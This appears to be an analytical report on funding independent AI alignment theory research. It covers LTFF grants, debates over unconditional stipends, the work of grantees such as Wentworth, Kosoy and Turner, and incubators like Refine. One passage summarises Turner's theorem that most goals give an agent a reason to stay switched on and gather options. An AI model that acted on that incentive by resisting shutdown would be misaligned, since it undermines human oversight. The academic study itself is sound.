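Wentworth thought the most common mistake newcomers made was having no model of the main obstacles to alignment, or of how their work would overcome them. He recommended starting with two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of applicants who could answer clearly got funding. Another commenter suggested that would-be independent researchers skim many research agendas and see whether they could judge for themselves which looked promising.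 The commenter thought anyone to whom they all looked the same was probably not suited to working independently. This test would not identify people who are confident but wrong about which agendas are promising.

Inexperience is mainly a reason to start working alone later. A beginner can learn the main obstacles first, as Byrnes did. He blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, then spent about a year blogging about different ones in his free time before applying to the LTFF. The fund rejected him but told him exactly what he was missing. Someone passed his application around, and a few months later he got a grant offer from a different source. His job supported him while he was most likely to be wrong, and some of the useful criticism he got came from applying for funding.

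Online forums are an uneven source of the criticism that solo researchers lack. An independent researcher commenting under Wentworth's guide said there were two about equally valid ways to see LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, either as open to every new idea or as a place where alignment researchers with particular tastes talk to one another. The commenter warned newcomers that good new ideas might not get much interest there, and advised them not to tie their self-worth to the forums. In Conjecture's announcement, Shimi wrote that the Alignment Forum gave little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to beginners.

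Part of the reason, according to Wentworth, is that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work. A researcher who gets no replies therefore cannot tell whether the idea is bad or nobody looked at it. This probably affects unfamiliar ideas most, the kind that solo work is supposed to produce. Wentworth's remedy was to message people and ask for comments, which he thought made them much more likely to answer.

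### Which claim each argument supports

| Argument | Freedom from direction | Solitude | No institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field lacks agreed methods | Supports | No support | Supports only if institutions impose agendas |
| Mentors pass on their assumptions | Supports | Counts against, since people must combine their ideas | No support |
| The whole community shares assumptions | Supports | Supports, but newcomers already hold many of them | Weak support |
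| Theory needs little equipment | No support | No support | Supports, for equipment only |
| Theorists have few outside checks | Counts against only if critics also choose the questions | Counts against | Counts against if the researcher cannot find critics elsewhere |
| Newcomers don't know the main obstacles | Counts against at first | Counts against | Counts against at first |

The case for working without direction is the strongest, at least for researchers who already know the field. The case for working in solitude is weak because it rests on a single argument, which the need for feedback largely defeats. Whether theorists need an institution depends on what they can get without one. Someone with savings, training and people willing to criticize their work may need very little from a university, but few beginners have all of these.

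Many arguments for solo grants are arguments for letting researchers direct their own work, and a funder could do that without leaving them to work alone. The need for criticism is a good reason to put theorists in touch with one another, but it doesn't mean the critics should decide what they work on.

### Paying young researchers without conditions

These differences mattered in 2024, when people argued over whether to pay able newcomers for several years with almost no conditions. The argument began in replies to the MATS report (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which reported that funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. The report drew on interviews with 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations and funders, so the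 finding is better founded than one person's impression. But what these people wanted may not be what would best solve the problem.

Benson-Tilsen objected that the report, which Kidd co-wrote, treated those two things as the same. He thought newcomers could help most directly by developing ideas outside existing approaches. Kidd answered that the report described the jobs and money available and made no claim about what ought to exist. He amended a footnote to say that theorists not working on current methods had few opportunities, and invited readers to correct him. Benson-Tilsen accepted that he had misread the phrase "talent needs".

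His proposal was to fund "a smart motivated youngster without a plan for 3 years with little evaluation". He also described a more cautious version, in which the person would get a year's salary and a review before renewal. His case went roughly as follows:

1. Existing approaches are unlikely to solve the central problems, so the field needs new ones.
2. Nobody can write a precise proposal for an idea that does not exist yet.
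3. Funders rely on people they trust, and on a general sense of what is important that spreads through thousands of small conversations.
4. That general sense favours existing approaches, so funders rarely support open-ended exploration.
5. Newcomers see no money for exploration and don't attempt it, which makes it look as if nobody wants to.

Benson-Tilsen said that his assumptions about how funders behave could be false. The LTFF's reliance on references fits step 3, but its grants to Kosoy and Turner suggest that step 4 has exceptions, at least for established researchers. Step 5 is harder to check, because funders cannot count people who never applied.

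Kidd said that even if he had far more money to give away, it was not clear that he should pay young researchers for one to three years with no questions asked if they lacked good mentors, ways to get useful feedback, support and, where necessary, access to the most advanced AI models. He also asked why MIRI did not offer such stipends together with mentorship. Benson-Tilsen, who stressed that he did not speak for MIRI, said he believed it saw almost no existing research as hopeful and did not expect this to change soon.

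Kidd described agent foundations as particularly short of good mentors and asked experienced researchers to come forward. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a later review, found the same pattern across technical research, with strong programmes for bringing in young people but too few senior researchers to guide them. The shortage is a good reason not to leave newcomers entirely alone, but a weaker reason not to pay them for several years, since someone with a secure income has more time to find critics.

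Kidd suggested that exploratory PhDs already offered much of what Benson-Tilsen wanted. A student might get three to five years of guaranteed money and, with a hands-off supervisor, enough freedom to try two or more risky agendas. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including the supervisor funding them. He knew, at least slightly, about a dozen professors on a list of those interested in the dangers of AI, and guessed that one or two of them would really welcome such a student. He also criticised a PhD fellowship for asking applicants for a technical specification of their research, because funders of exploration want something that nobody can specify in advance.

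Another commenter sided with Benson-Tilsen after looking through the same list. This person would happily have recommended three or four of the professors, if those professors agreed at the start to exploratory goals and did not require publications. About ten more seemed possible but probably not very good. The commenter thought a PhD could make sense for someone who needed stable money but seemed "nuts" for a funder who wanted new approaches, and suggested creating environments with some of a university's advantages and fewer of its pressures. These were quick judgements by two people who already doubted the PhD route, so they are weak evidence about the professors.

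In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that funders may have already tried the idea. The commenter compared the choice to a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. The commenter said funders had supported young researchers many times through upskilling and career-change grants, and no field-changing research had resulted. The commenter, who had benefited from such support, had no statistics and saw this as a small reason to raise the bar for funding.

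The reply was that these grants had not tested the proposal, and it included a design for a better trial. Each researcher would get at least two years of funding with few required outputs. Evaluators would select people based on how their thinking developed over at least a year of light mentorship, and would value a good criticism as much as a constructive idea. Established alignment researchers would each award about five places. Assuming a stipend of $60,000 a year, five places would cost $600,000 over two years, or two-thirds of the starting money of the LTFF's successor.

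This design lets the newcomer choose the questions but adds a mentor and careful screening before the long stipend begins. It addresses part of Kidd's objection, but it would take up more of experienced researchers' already scarce time.

Kidd later moved some way towards this view. He still considered mentorship and criticism from peers "incredibly valuable" and disagreed with Benson-Tilsen about how useful MATS was to new researchers. But he agreed that people just leaving the programme should not feel pushed to write highly competitive grant applications so early in their careers. He wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline, and said he was working on something like this.

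## What did funded solo theorists produce?

A few solo grant recipients have produced definitions and theorems that other alignment researchers later used. For most of the others, the public record contains only a sentence or two about their plans. The evidence is one outside review of early LTFF grants, the fund's own descriptions and renewals, and the published work of theorists who stayed in the field for years.

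### An outside review of the early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere reviewed the outcomes of grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The review took place in 2021, when grantees had had at least two years to work. Sempere worked mostly alone, running short searches on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each person, and aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the effort. The idea came from Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 from the fund in April 2019. Sempere set aside five grants totaling $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows.

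| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

The success rate depends heavily on the last category. Its six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the rest, so they affect the rate even more when grants are weighted by size.

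| Assumption about the six unclear grants | Successful share of grants | Successful share of money |
|---|---|---|
| All of them failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Leave them out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All of them succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is below even the most pessimistic count of grants, and did not explain the difference. Sempere may have had a stricter standard in mind than the table's "as successful as expected", which a grant could easily meet if nobody expected much from it. Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, in which a few successes make up for many failures.

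Assuming that all six failed is probably too harsh. Sempere first treated a missing online presence as a bad sign, then followed up on some of the grants and found that several people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. This matters especially for theorists, whose output may be notes that only a few colleagues have read.

Grantees who had already been doing the work they applied to do seemed to fare much better. Sempere took this to suggest a model in which people prove themselves through unpaid work and get paid later, but warned that it has tradeoffs. Presumably one is that it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

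The success rate for theory can't be worked out from the review. Only four of the grants in those two rounds were for alignment theory. Sempere published individual verdicts only for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, and a community centre in Moscow, and kept the rest private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. All four theory grants could therefore be among the successes, the failures or the unclear cases, and some may be among the five that Sempere left out.

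Theory is harder to assess than Miles's videos because a theorist usually doesn't have even a view count. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, which anyone can look up. Even so, Sempere thought the important question was whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which nobody had measured.

### How many theory grants there were

The figures below are a rough count based on the LTFF's public reports. They cover single-person grants whose published descriptions are mainly about concepts, formal theory or the foundations of agency. They exclude grants for learning the field, grants for experiments, and grants described only as "alignment research".

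| Period | Theory grants | Money | Share of the money in those reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (three rounds) | 8 | $230,000 | 13% |
| September 2020 | 1 | $30,000 | 8% |
| 2021 (three reports) | 6 | about $227,000 | 5% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 17 | about $806,000 | 6% |
| **Total** | **32** | **about $1.29 million** | **about 6%** |

The 32 grants went to 26 people. The median grant was $30,000 and the average about $40,000. The fund made theory grants more often as it grew, but their share of its money roughly halved after 2019 because its other spending grew faster.

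These totals are minimums. They leave out the 13 grants, worth $488,350, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, and grants to people who asked to be left out of the public reports. They also leave out a grant of roughly $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy in late 2020, which Bergal and colleagues mentioned only when the fund supported her again. The count stops in April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported another 141 grants of all kinds, worth $5.4 million, in *May 2023 to March 2024*.

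Theory is also hard to separate from other work. Eight more grants in the last period arguably count as theory, including $220,000 to Alex Turner for a mixture of theory and experiments. Including all eight would bring the period's share to about 10%.

The fund's grants paid very different amounts per month. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for 18 months of research and study on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. That comes to about $1,700 a month. John Wentworth's largest grant, in September 2022, was $180,000 for one year, or $15,000 a month. The fund paid some people enough to live on cheaply while they tried something, and others a professional salary.

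Some later grants also funded people to continue work they had begun in a programme. Nicky Pochinkov, Matt MacDermott and David Udell all received grants for theoretical or conceptual work after taking part in SERI MATS, and Udell was to work with a team. This makes it hard to say what the solo part of their careers produced.

### What the 2019 grantees set out to do

The first eight theory grants were more varied than the label "agent foundations" suggests. Four went to what the Long-Term Future Fund called deconfusion research. According to the fund, Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study biology to understand safe exploration, meaning how a system can try new things without causing a disaster. Most mutations neither kill the organism nor destroy its ecosystem, which is surprising in such complicated systems. Kunapuli hoped to learn how a system can keep working while its parts change.

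Anand Srinivasan wanted a framework for proving, from an AI system's architecture and training, what the system can and cannot represent. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It can represent patterns on a Go board and sequences of future moves, which are too limited to express a plan to take over anything. Researchers can see this by intuition, but intuition may fail for more general systems. David Girardo looked for the basic components of hierarchical abstractions, using several branches of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience.

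The Long-Term Future Fund made two more grants in its *August 2019* (2019) round. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel received $30,000 to study self-reference, or how systems reason about themselves, with tools from category theory and related fields. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics doctoral student at MIT, received $20,000 for the fourth deconfusion project, to look for better ways to describe complex systems at several scales at once.

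All eight grantees had some connection to MIRI. MIRI researchers were to assess the work of Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Girardo and Siegenfeld. Gietelink Oldenziel had been offered an internship there and was to report regularly to its staff during about 18 months of research. According to Habryka's write-ups in *Long-Term Future Fund*, Wentworth and Daniel Demski had developed their ideas at MIRI's summer programmes. Turner, who was working on a doctorate elsewhere, planned to study parts of MIRI's research agenda.

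This gave the grantees informed readers, which many solo researchers lack, but it also meant that one organisation supplied much of the judgement of the work's quality. The fund wrote its write-ups before the research was done, and comments sent privately to a grantee or a funder leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell how most of these projects turned out. A missing paper would not show that a project had failed, because although Siegenfeld planned to publish one, some of the others may have aimed only to clarify their own thinking and that of a few colleagues.

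Turner and Wentworth both returned for more money several times, which at least shows that managers who had seen their work wanted more of it. A grantee's failure to return doesn't show the opposite, because they may have found a job or another funder.

Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner have the longest public records among the theorists the fund supported, so their results are the easiest to assess. For the same reason, their results show what solo grants can lead to but are little evidence of how often that happens.

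### John Wentworth and natural abstractions

Wentworth left a job in data science in late 2018 and received his first LTFF grant a year later. The fund's managers recommended four grants to him in under three years:

- $30,000 in November 2019, for a theory of abstraction
- $35,000 in early 2021, for tools to test one of its central claims
- $50,000 in late 2021, for six months of general research
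- $180,000 in September 2022, for a year's work on applications

The total of $295,000 is more than a fifth of the money counted above. A private donor paid the third grant on the fund's recommendation. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021* that such open-ended work might have gone beyond what the charity could fund.

Wentworth wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. People describe the world with a small set of concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", that leave out nearly all the detail. The hypothesis is that very different minds will tend to arrive at these same concepts because the world itself makes them useful. If so, a trained AI system might already have a concept close to what its designers mean by, say, human wellbeing, and part of aligning it would be finding that concept and making it the system's goal.

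Wentworth's early work defined an abstraction as a summary that keeps the information relevant far away and drops the rest. For a gas in a box, such a summary would keep the total energy, which you can estimate from any large part of the gas and which is very useful for predicting what the gas will do an hour later. It would drop the exact position of any one molecule, which is almost useless for that prediction.

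Later work with David Lorell produced a sharper definition and a short theorem. Take two parts of a system, X and Y, such as the first and second halves of a long series of tosses of a bent coin. Call a variable M a *mediator* if, once you know M, X tells you nothing more about Y. Call a variable R *redundant* if you can work it out from X alone and also from Y alone. The coin's bias is a mediator, and with enough tosses it is also very nearly redundant. In the exact case, the argument goes as follows:

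1. Once M is known, X and Y are independent.
2. R is a function of X, and it is also a function of Y.
3. So once M is known, R is independent of itself.
4. Only a constant is independent of itself, so knowing M fixes R.

Every mediator therefore contains all the information in every redundant variable. If two minds make the same predictions about X and Y, and each uses a variable that is both a mediator and redundant, then each variable determines the other, so the two minds have found the same concept. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, as is usual in practice.

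This is real progress on the original question because it replaces a vague idea about natural concepts with checkable conditions. But the theorem applies only where variables meeting those conditions exist. It doesn't show that trees or human values meet them, or that neural networks use variables that do, and these were the parts of the hypothesis that mattered most for alignment.

In 2021 Wentworth also proposed a programme called selection theorems, which aims to prove that a process that selects systems for doing well, such as evolution or neural network training, will tend to produce systems with a particular internal structure. Other people took it up fairly quickly. In 2022 and early 2023 the LTFF made three grants, totalling about $224,000, for work on modularity, which means that a system consists of fairly separate parts, as an animal consists of organs. David Hahnemann and Luan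 Ademi received $26,342 for a project whose grant description called modularity a subproblem of selection theorems. Lucius Bushnaq and various colleagues received $125,000 and $72,560 to study modularity in neural networks.

These follow-on grants are a sign of Wentworth's influence, but a weaker one than adoption of his work by researchers with no connection to him or his funder. The same fund paid for all of the grants and often relied on the same small circle for references.

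The managers themselves thought highly of the work. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six gave the second grant the maximum score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated it, reported that MIRI theorists Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were also enthusiastic. Hubinger wanted to give proven researchers "a sort of tenure" so they could pursue ideas that others doubted. He did not expect the planned test to change his mind much about whether alignment might happen by default, but he thought it was the right question to ask.

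Wentworth was self-employed throughout this period, but he worked increasingly with other people. Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with him. Wentworth was also one of the first mentors at SERI MATS and gave references for other applicants to the LTFF. Within about three years of his first grant, he was one of the people newer theorists relied on for training and for recommendations to funders.

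### Vanessa Kosoy and the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's research agenda starts from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a learner can do with limited data and computing power. A standard measure is *regret*, the difference between the reward a learner collects and the reward it would have collected had it known the best strategy from the start. Kosoy wants theorems that guarantee low regret for agents in realistic conditions, and then for agents that must learn a person's goals in order to help that person.

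A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that the truth, or something very close to it, is on the list. But an agent is only a small part of the world, so its hypotheses cannot include a complete and accurate model of it. An agent that reasons about other agents as clever as itself has the same problem.

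Kosoy and Alexander Appel answered this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each strategy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and picks the strategy for which that value is highest.

A simple example is a stream of digits in which every second digit is always 0 and the others follow no pattern the agent can discover. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the patternless digits, and may be badly wrong about them. An infra-Bayesian can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0, and the rest could be anything", which uses the known pattern without assigning specific probabilities to the other digits. Offered even-money bets, it bets on the digits it can predict and declines the others, since in the worst case it would lose.

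Economists and statisticians had used sets of probabilities and worst-case choice long before this. Much of the new work went into the rule for updating on evidence, which must keep an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plan, and into showing that such agents can learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy applied the approach to the problem of choosing among slot machines. Each machine has a set of possible payout distributions, and an opponent picks one from the set on every turn. For certain kinds of machine, Kosoy gave an algorithm and proved an upper bound on its regret.

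That is a conventional mathematical result, which specialists in learning theory can check without caring about AI alignment. Its connection to alignment is less direct, because someone still has to show that the theory covers agents like the ones companies build and that it leads to a way of giving them the right goals. Habryka, who recommended the 2023 grant, guessed that the main benefit would be to expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works.

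Kosoy was a solo researcher mostly in a formal sense. MIRI and the LTFF shared the cost of her 2023 stipend, and Appel was a co-author from early on. Kosoy later led a group working on the agenda at ALTER, an Israeli organisation whose founder, David Manheim, had also received LTFF money.

The work is so technical that others have had trouble learning it. The LTFF gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before joining SERI MATS. Habryka had heard that the best introduction was an interview with Kosoy on Daniel Filan's podcast, which the fund also supported. An agenda that takes months to learn will have few critics, so its quality is hard to judge by how many people adopt it.

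### Alex Turner and power-seeking

Turner changed direction more than the other theorists. The fund gave him about $30,000 in each of four years, including the 2019 grant, for work on power-seeking and on avoiding side effects and for a research fellowship. It then recommended the $220,000 in 2023.

The second grant, which the Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2020, was for understanding when AI designs would seek power over their environment. People worried about AI had long argued informally that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Turner wanted to know whether this could be proved. The core of the argument is counting outcomes. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank the four outcomes in any order, its favourite is one of those three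 in 75% of cases, so staying on is better for most possible goals.

Turner and four co-authors generalized this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most possible goals. The theorem applies to perfectly optimal agents, which no trained system is, and training does not draw goals at random from all possible ones, so the result falls well short of predicting how actual AI systems will behave. According to Habryka, people kept reading too much into it, partly because of its academic presentation, and Turner seemed to regret that too.

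Even with this limit, the paper turned a loose argument into one with stated assumptions that critics could attack. By 2022 Turner had moved on to shard theory, an account of how training might give a system many context-dependent motivations instead of one overall goal. He then led a team of five that received $115,411 for experiments on steering a network's behaviour by changing its internal activity.

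Turner was the least solitary of the three. When he received his first grant, he was a doctoral student with an adviser and had already worked with DeepMind's safety team on impact measures. He later took a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The grants gave him time away from teaching and freedom to choose his topic. His case is better evidence for using grants to supplement an academic post than to replace one.

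### Grants with less to show in public

Two other grantees received renewed support, although their work was harder to assess from outside. Joe Collman received $10,000, then $25,000, then $35,000 between 2019 and 2021, mainly to study debate between AI systems. By the time of the second grant he was collaborating with Beth Barnes at OpenAI.

*July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, includes an assessment of Collman's progress by Adam Gleave, the manager who recommended the second and third grants. Collman had found a new problem with debate, which Gleave was glad to see in the literature, although he thought debate faced more pressing ones. Collman had also proposed splitting a debater into separate agents, one of which would not know certain facts about its own position. Gleave found this promising but couldn't evaluate it fully because there was no detailed write-up yet. After several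 years of funding, he would normally have expected a clearer record of finished projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk, but said he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

This is probably the hardest decision a funder of theory faces, because for a year or two a researcher who has made real but unwritten progress can look much the same as one who is slowly getting stuck. Gleave could interview Collman and hear from people who had worked with him. Someone searching the web, as Sempere did, would have had much less to go on.

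Adam Shimi received $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research after a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and he later received a top-up of $17,355. He planned to formalize goal-directedness, the property of behaving as if one has a goal. Gleave particularly liked a literature review Shimi had written on the subject, and thought the field undervalued work that explains and organizes existing ideas. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but expected the attempts to reveal hidden assumptions.

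Gleave recommended the grant although he was generally reluctant to fund long stretches of solo research. Hubinger was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, and Shimi was looking for a permanent position, which the pandemic had made hard to find. Shimi eventually joined Conjecture, where he set up Refine.

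## What did incubators and short theory programmes produce?

Adam Shimi set up Refine to produce alignment researchers with radically different agendas, and by his own count it produced none. Its five participants valued it highly, though, and at least two of them went on to help build research organisations. Programme organisers publish more about their results than solo grantees do, but they choose the measures and usually do the counting themselves, so their figures are weaker evidence than an outside review like Sempere's.

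### How Refine worked

Refine's three months in 2022 began in France for administrative reasons and ended at Conjecture's London offices. According to Conjecture's launch announcement, participants would get travel, housing, a desk, about $3,000 a month after tax, and help applying for funding afterwards. They did not have to work on Conjecture's research. Shimi wanted "research bets" he would not have thought of himself, meaning ideas promising enough to try for a few months. Each participant was to finish with one bet that deserved another six months of work and could attract funding.

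The programme's launch announcement described a month of studying the alignment problem and the assumptions behind each existing approach. By the time Shimi had chosen the cohort, he had replaced this with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers come to know things. Ten weeks of generating ideas, getting feedback and writing would follow.

Shimi also held "blog post days" at Refine, when everyone tried to publish something. The first came after a week of readings and exercises. The second, a week into the research, produced fewer posts, though Shimi thought the people who published nothing had still done interesting work. The third stretched over most of a week. By then, one participant was trying out a research support role and did not write. Shimi was still pushing the others to produce ideas, and left most of the explaining to outsiders until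 October, the last month.

Shimi, as the generalist mentor, commented on all five participants' ideas. The participants had no individual mentors, but they could talk to Conjecture's staff and to one another.

The participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Shimi reported in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that two of them had deep experience of the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Gietelink Oldenziel had first tried working independently, with an LTFF grant for theory that he received in 2019.

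It is unclear how much the LTFF paid for Refine. The closest entry in the list that Bergal and colleagues published is $234,121 to Jessica Cooper in March 2022, to try out a London organisation that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. Shimi traced the idea for Refine partly to an independent lab he had planned with Cooper, so this grant may have funded Refine, although neither he nor the fund linked the two. If all of it went to Refine, the programme cost about $47,000 per participant, including a stipend of about $9,000.

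### Zero out of five

Shimi gave his verdict in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, which appeared in November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended. The five participants had ended up as follows:

- Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still building a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping other people to enter or do alignment research.
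- One felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

Judging Refine only by its aim, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 and called the pilot a failure. An organiser has little reason to invent such a bad result, so this is one of the more believable figures these programmes have published. It is still one person's judgement of what counts as radically different, made very early.

Shimi was much happier with Refine's other results. The participants published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. Several had become more productive, and all had met many other researchers. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

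These results are harder to rely on. The survey had only five respondents, and people tend to be generous when they have spent three months with the person asking. Readers can at least judge the posts for themselves. On the AI Alignment Forum's page for Refine, eight of the participants' posts have between 12 and 23 points, while Shimi's announcement of the programme has 45 and his retrospective on it has 51. Votes are a crude measure, though, and several of the participants' posts were never meant to introduce a new agenda. For example, Chin wrote a newcomer's guide to the field, and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote a list of posts he would never write.

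The original plan included a better test, for which Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth had agreed to read the output of at least some participants and report whether it excited them. Shimi's retrospective only summarises what outside researchers thought. Several had told him that the participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end, and he gave this praise extra weight because researchers in the field are usually so negative. He added in a footnote that there had also been negative feedback, and that some participants already worked in alignment. Without the individual judgements, outsiders can't tell how much of the praise was for people who had a deep model before they came.

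### Why Refine missed its aim

Shimi blamed the result on a failure to optimize for the aim, and he found this failure at three stages.

He had advertised for applicants on the websites, Slack groups and Discord servers of effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and he thought he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He believed every training programme he knew of had some version of this problem.

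Shimi thought a programme like Refine had to select very hard for four traits. Participants should want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and change their minds. Most of the cohort did well on these, but everyone needed to improve on at least one.

Participants spent much of their time discussing two of Shimi's own frameworks and getting feedback on their ideas. Looking back, he wanted more explicit exercises, such as building a theory of change, which sets out how a piece of research would lead to a solution. He also wanted participants to find as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment early on, and to get a broad tour of current research. They learned only gradually what made alignment hard, so he had spent much of his effort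 as a mentor translating their ideas into something relevant to the problem.

The third explanation is the most convincing, because the missing tour closely resembles the month of study in the launch announcement. It would also have been the easiest failure to fix. The first two are harder to fix together, because a sociologist recruited from outside the community is less likely to want to work on conceptual alignment immediately and would need longer to learn the problem. Three months might be enough for someone who already knows the field, or for someone with an unusual background, but probably not for someone who has to learn the field and then depart from it.

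The explanations are also one organiser's guesses about one cohort. Shimi could not say what would have happened if he had changed only the recruitment or only the content.

### Was it the right aim?

Shimi had also come to doubt the aim. He argued that creating new researchers and directions postpones the hardest part of the work, which is finding out what needs to be done to solve alignment and who is best placed to do it. Passing those questions on to the next generation can make sense for a field with plenty of time, and might be best for someone with no ideas of their own. But Shimi thought he had a plan, which he was pursuing with his epistemology team at Conjecture. He also considered himself worse at field-building than almost every field-builder he knew. He decided not to run another cohort.

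This is a good reason for Shimi to do something else, but little evidence about whether someone better suited should run an incubator. When a reader asked whether Refine had left a gap, he answered that the main gap he expected MATS to leave was in reaching people with very different backgrounds, and that there was a fair chance PIBBSS would do that. He also pointed out that when he conceived Refine, people outside America had no programme to join in person, and no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. Both had changed by late 2022.

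Others thought Shimi had judged Refine too harshly. In a later online discussion, one commenter argued that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. By this standard Refine had two successes out of five. Another commenter wanted to ask established researchers whether participants were well on the way to developing promising directions, including whether they were resourceful, could both produce and discard ideas, and faced the hard parts of the problem. The feedback Shimi received suggests that Refine might have done fairly well on this test, although nobody seems to have applied it systematically.

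The two commenters agreed that three months was too short. One added that a much longer programme would have to be very good, because participants might have used the time better elsewhere. The objection applies less to a three-month programme, which may be why so many programmes are short.

### Where the participants went

Public records show what four of the five did next, and they look better than the verdict of November 2022 would suggest.

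Leake received $30,000 from the LTFF in February 2023 for six months of independent work on formal alignment and agent foundations. She then founded Orthogonal, an agent foundations research organisation, and her forum profile lists her as its co-founder and head of research. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the group largely shared MIRI's model of the risk from AI and wanted to communicate with MIRI about research. Orthogonal was still active in July 2026, when allai.events' *Research Talks* listed a talk in Finland by one of its researchers. Founding an organisation that has lasted for years is a substantial result, although Orthogonal's closeness to MIRI would probably keep it from counting as radically different.

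Bricman received $50,182 from the LTFF in November 2022 for a year's stipend and computing costs. His project was on debate between large language models, which was also an established approach.

Gietelink Oldenziel has become an organiser as well as a theorist. His forum profile includes posts announcing two ILIAD conferences on theoretical alignment, a 2025 agent foundations event at Carnegie Mellon University, and the research organisation Timaeus. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, and on developmental interpretability, which uses that theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. He was still writing about the field in October 2026.

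Timaeus is the best candidate for the kind of unfamiliar approach Refine was meant to encourage, because it started from a branch of mathematics outside the usual alignment agendas. But it is the work of several people, and Gietelink Oldenziel had been doing funded theoretical research since 2019, so he may well have arrived at this approach without Refine.

Linsefors, a former Refine participant, mentored at a theory seminar in 2026. Having a former participant teach newcomers is a success for field-building, but Refine's original score did not count it.

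### Two other designs

Shimi's explanations suggest two changes that organisers could make. They could recruit from other disciplines, as PIBBSS did in the same summer as Refine. They could also stop expecting a fundable idea after a few months, as the organisers of AFFINE, a seminar on aligning superintelligent AI, did in 2026. Neither programme was a test of Shimi's explanations, and both differed from Refine in several other ways.

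| | Refine, 2022 | PIBBSS fellowship, 2022 | AFFINE seminar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | About 3 months | 12 weeks, after a 6-week reading group | 1 month |
| **Participants** | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| **Recruited from** | Mostly the alignment community and its neighbours | Other academic disciplines | Mostly science and technology, with varying knowledge of alignment |
| **Main source of feedback** | One generalist mentor | 14 alignment researchers as mentors | Other participants, plus 19 listed mentors |
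| **Support** | About $3,000 a month, travel, housing | $3,000 a month, help with travel and housing | Food and lodging |
| **Expected result** | A new research bet worth funding | Progress on a research project | Better understanding, with no output required |
| **Organisers' main result** | 0 of 5 met the aim | 6 to 10 of 20 made interesting progress | Average recommendation of 9.1 out of 10 |

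The programmes can't be ranked by the bottom row, because each programme's organisers measured something different. For example, a PIBBSS fellow could make interesting progress without having their own agenda.

### PIBBSS and scholars from other fields

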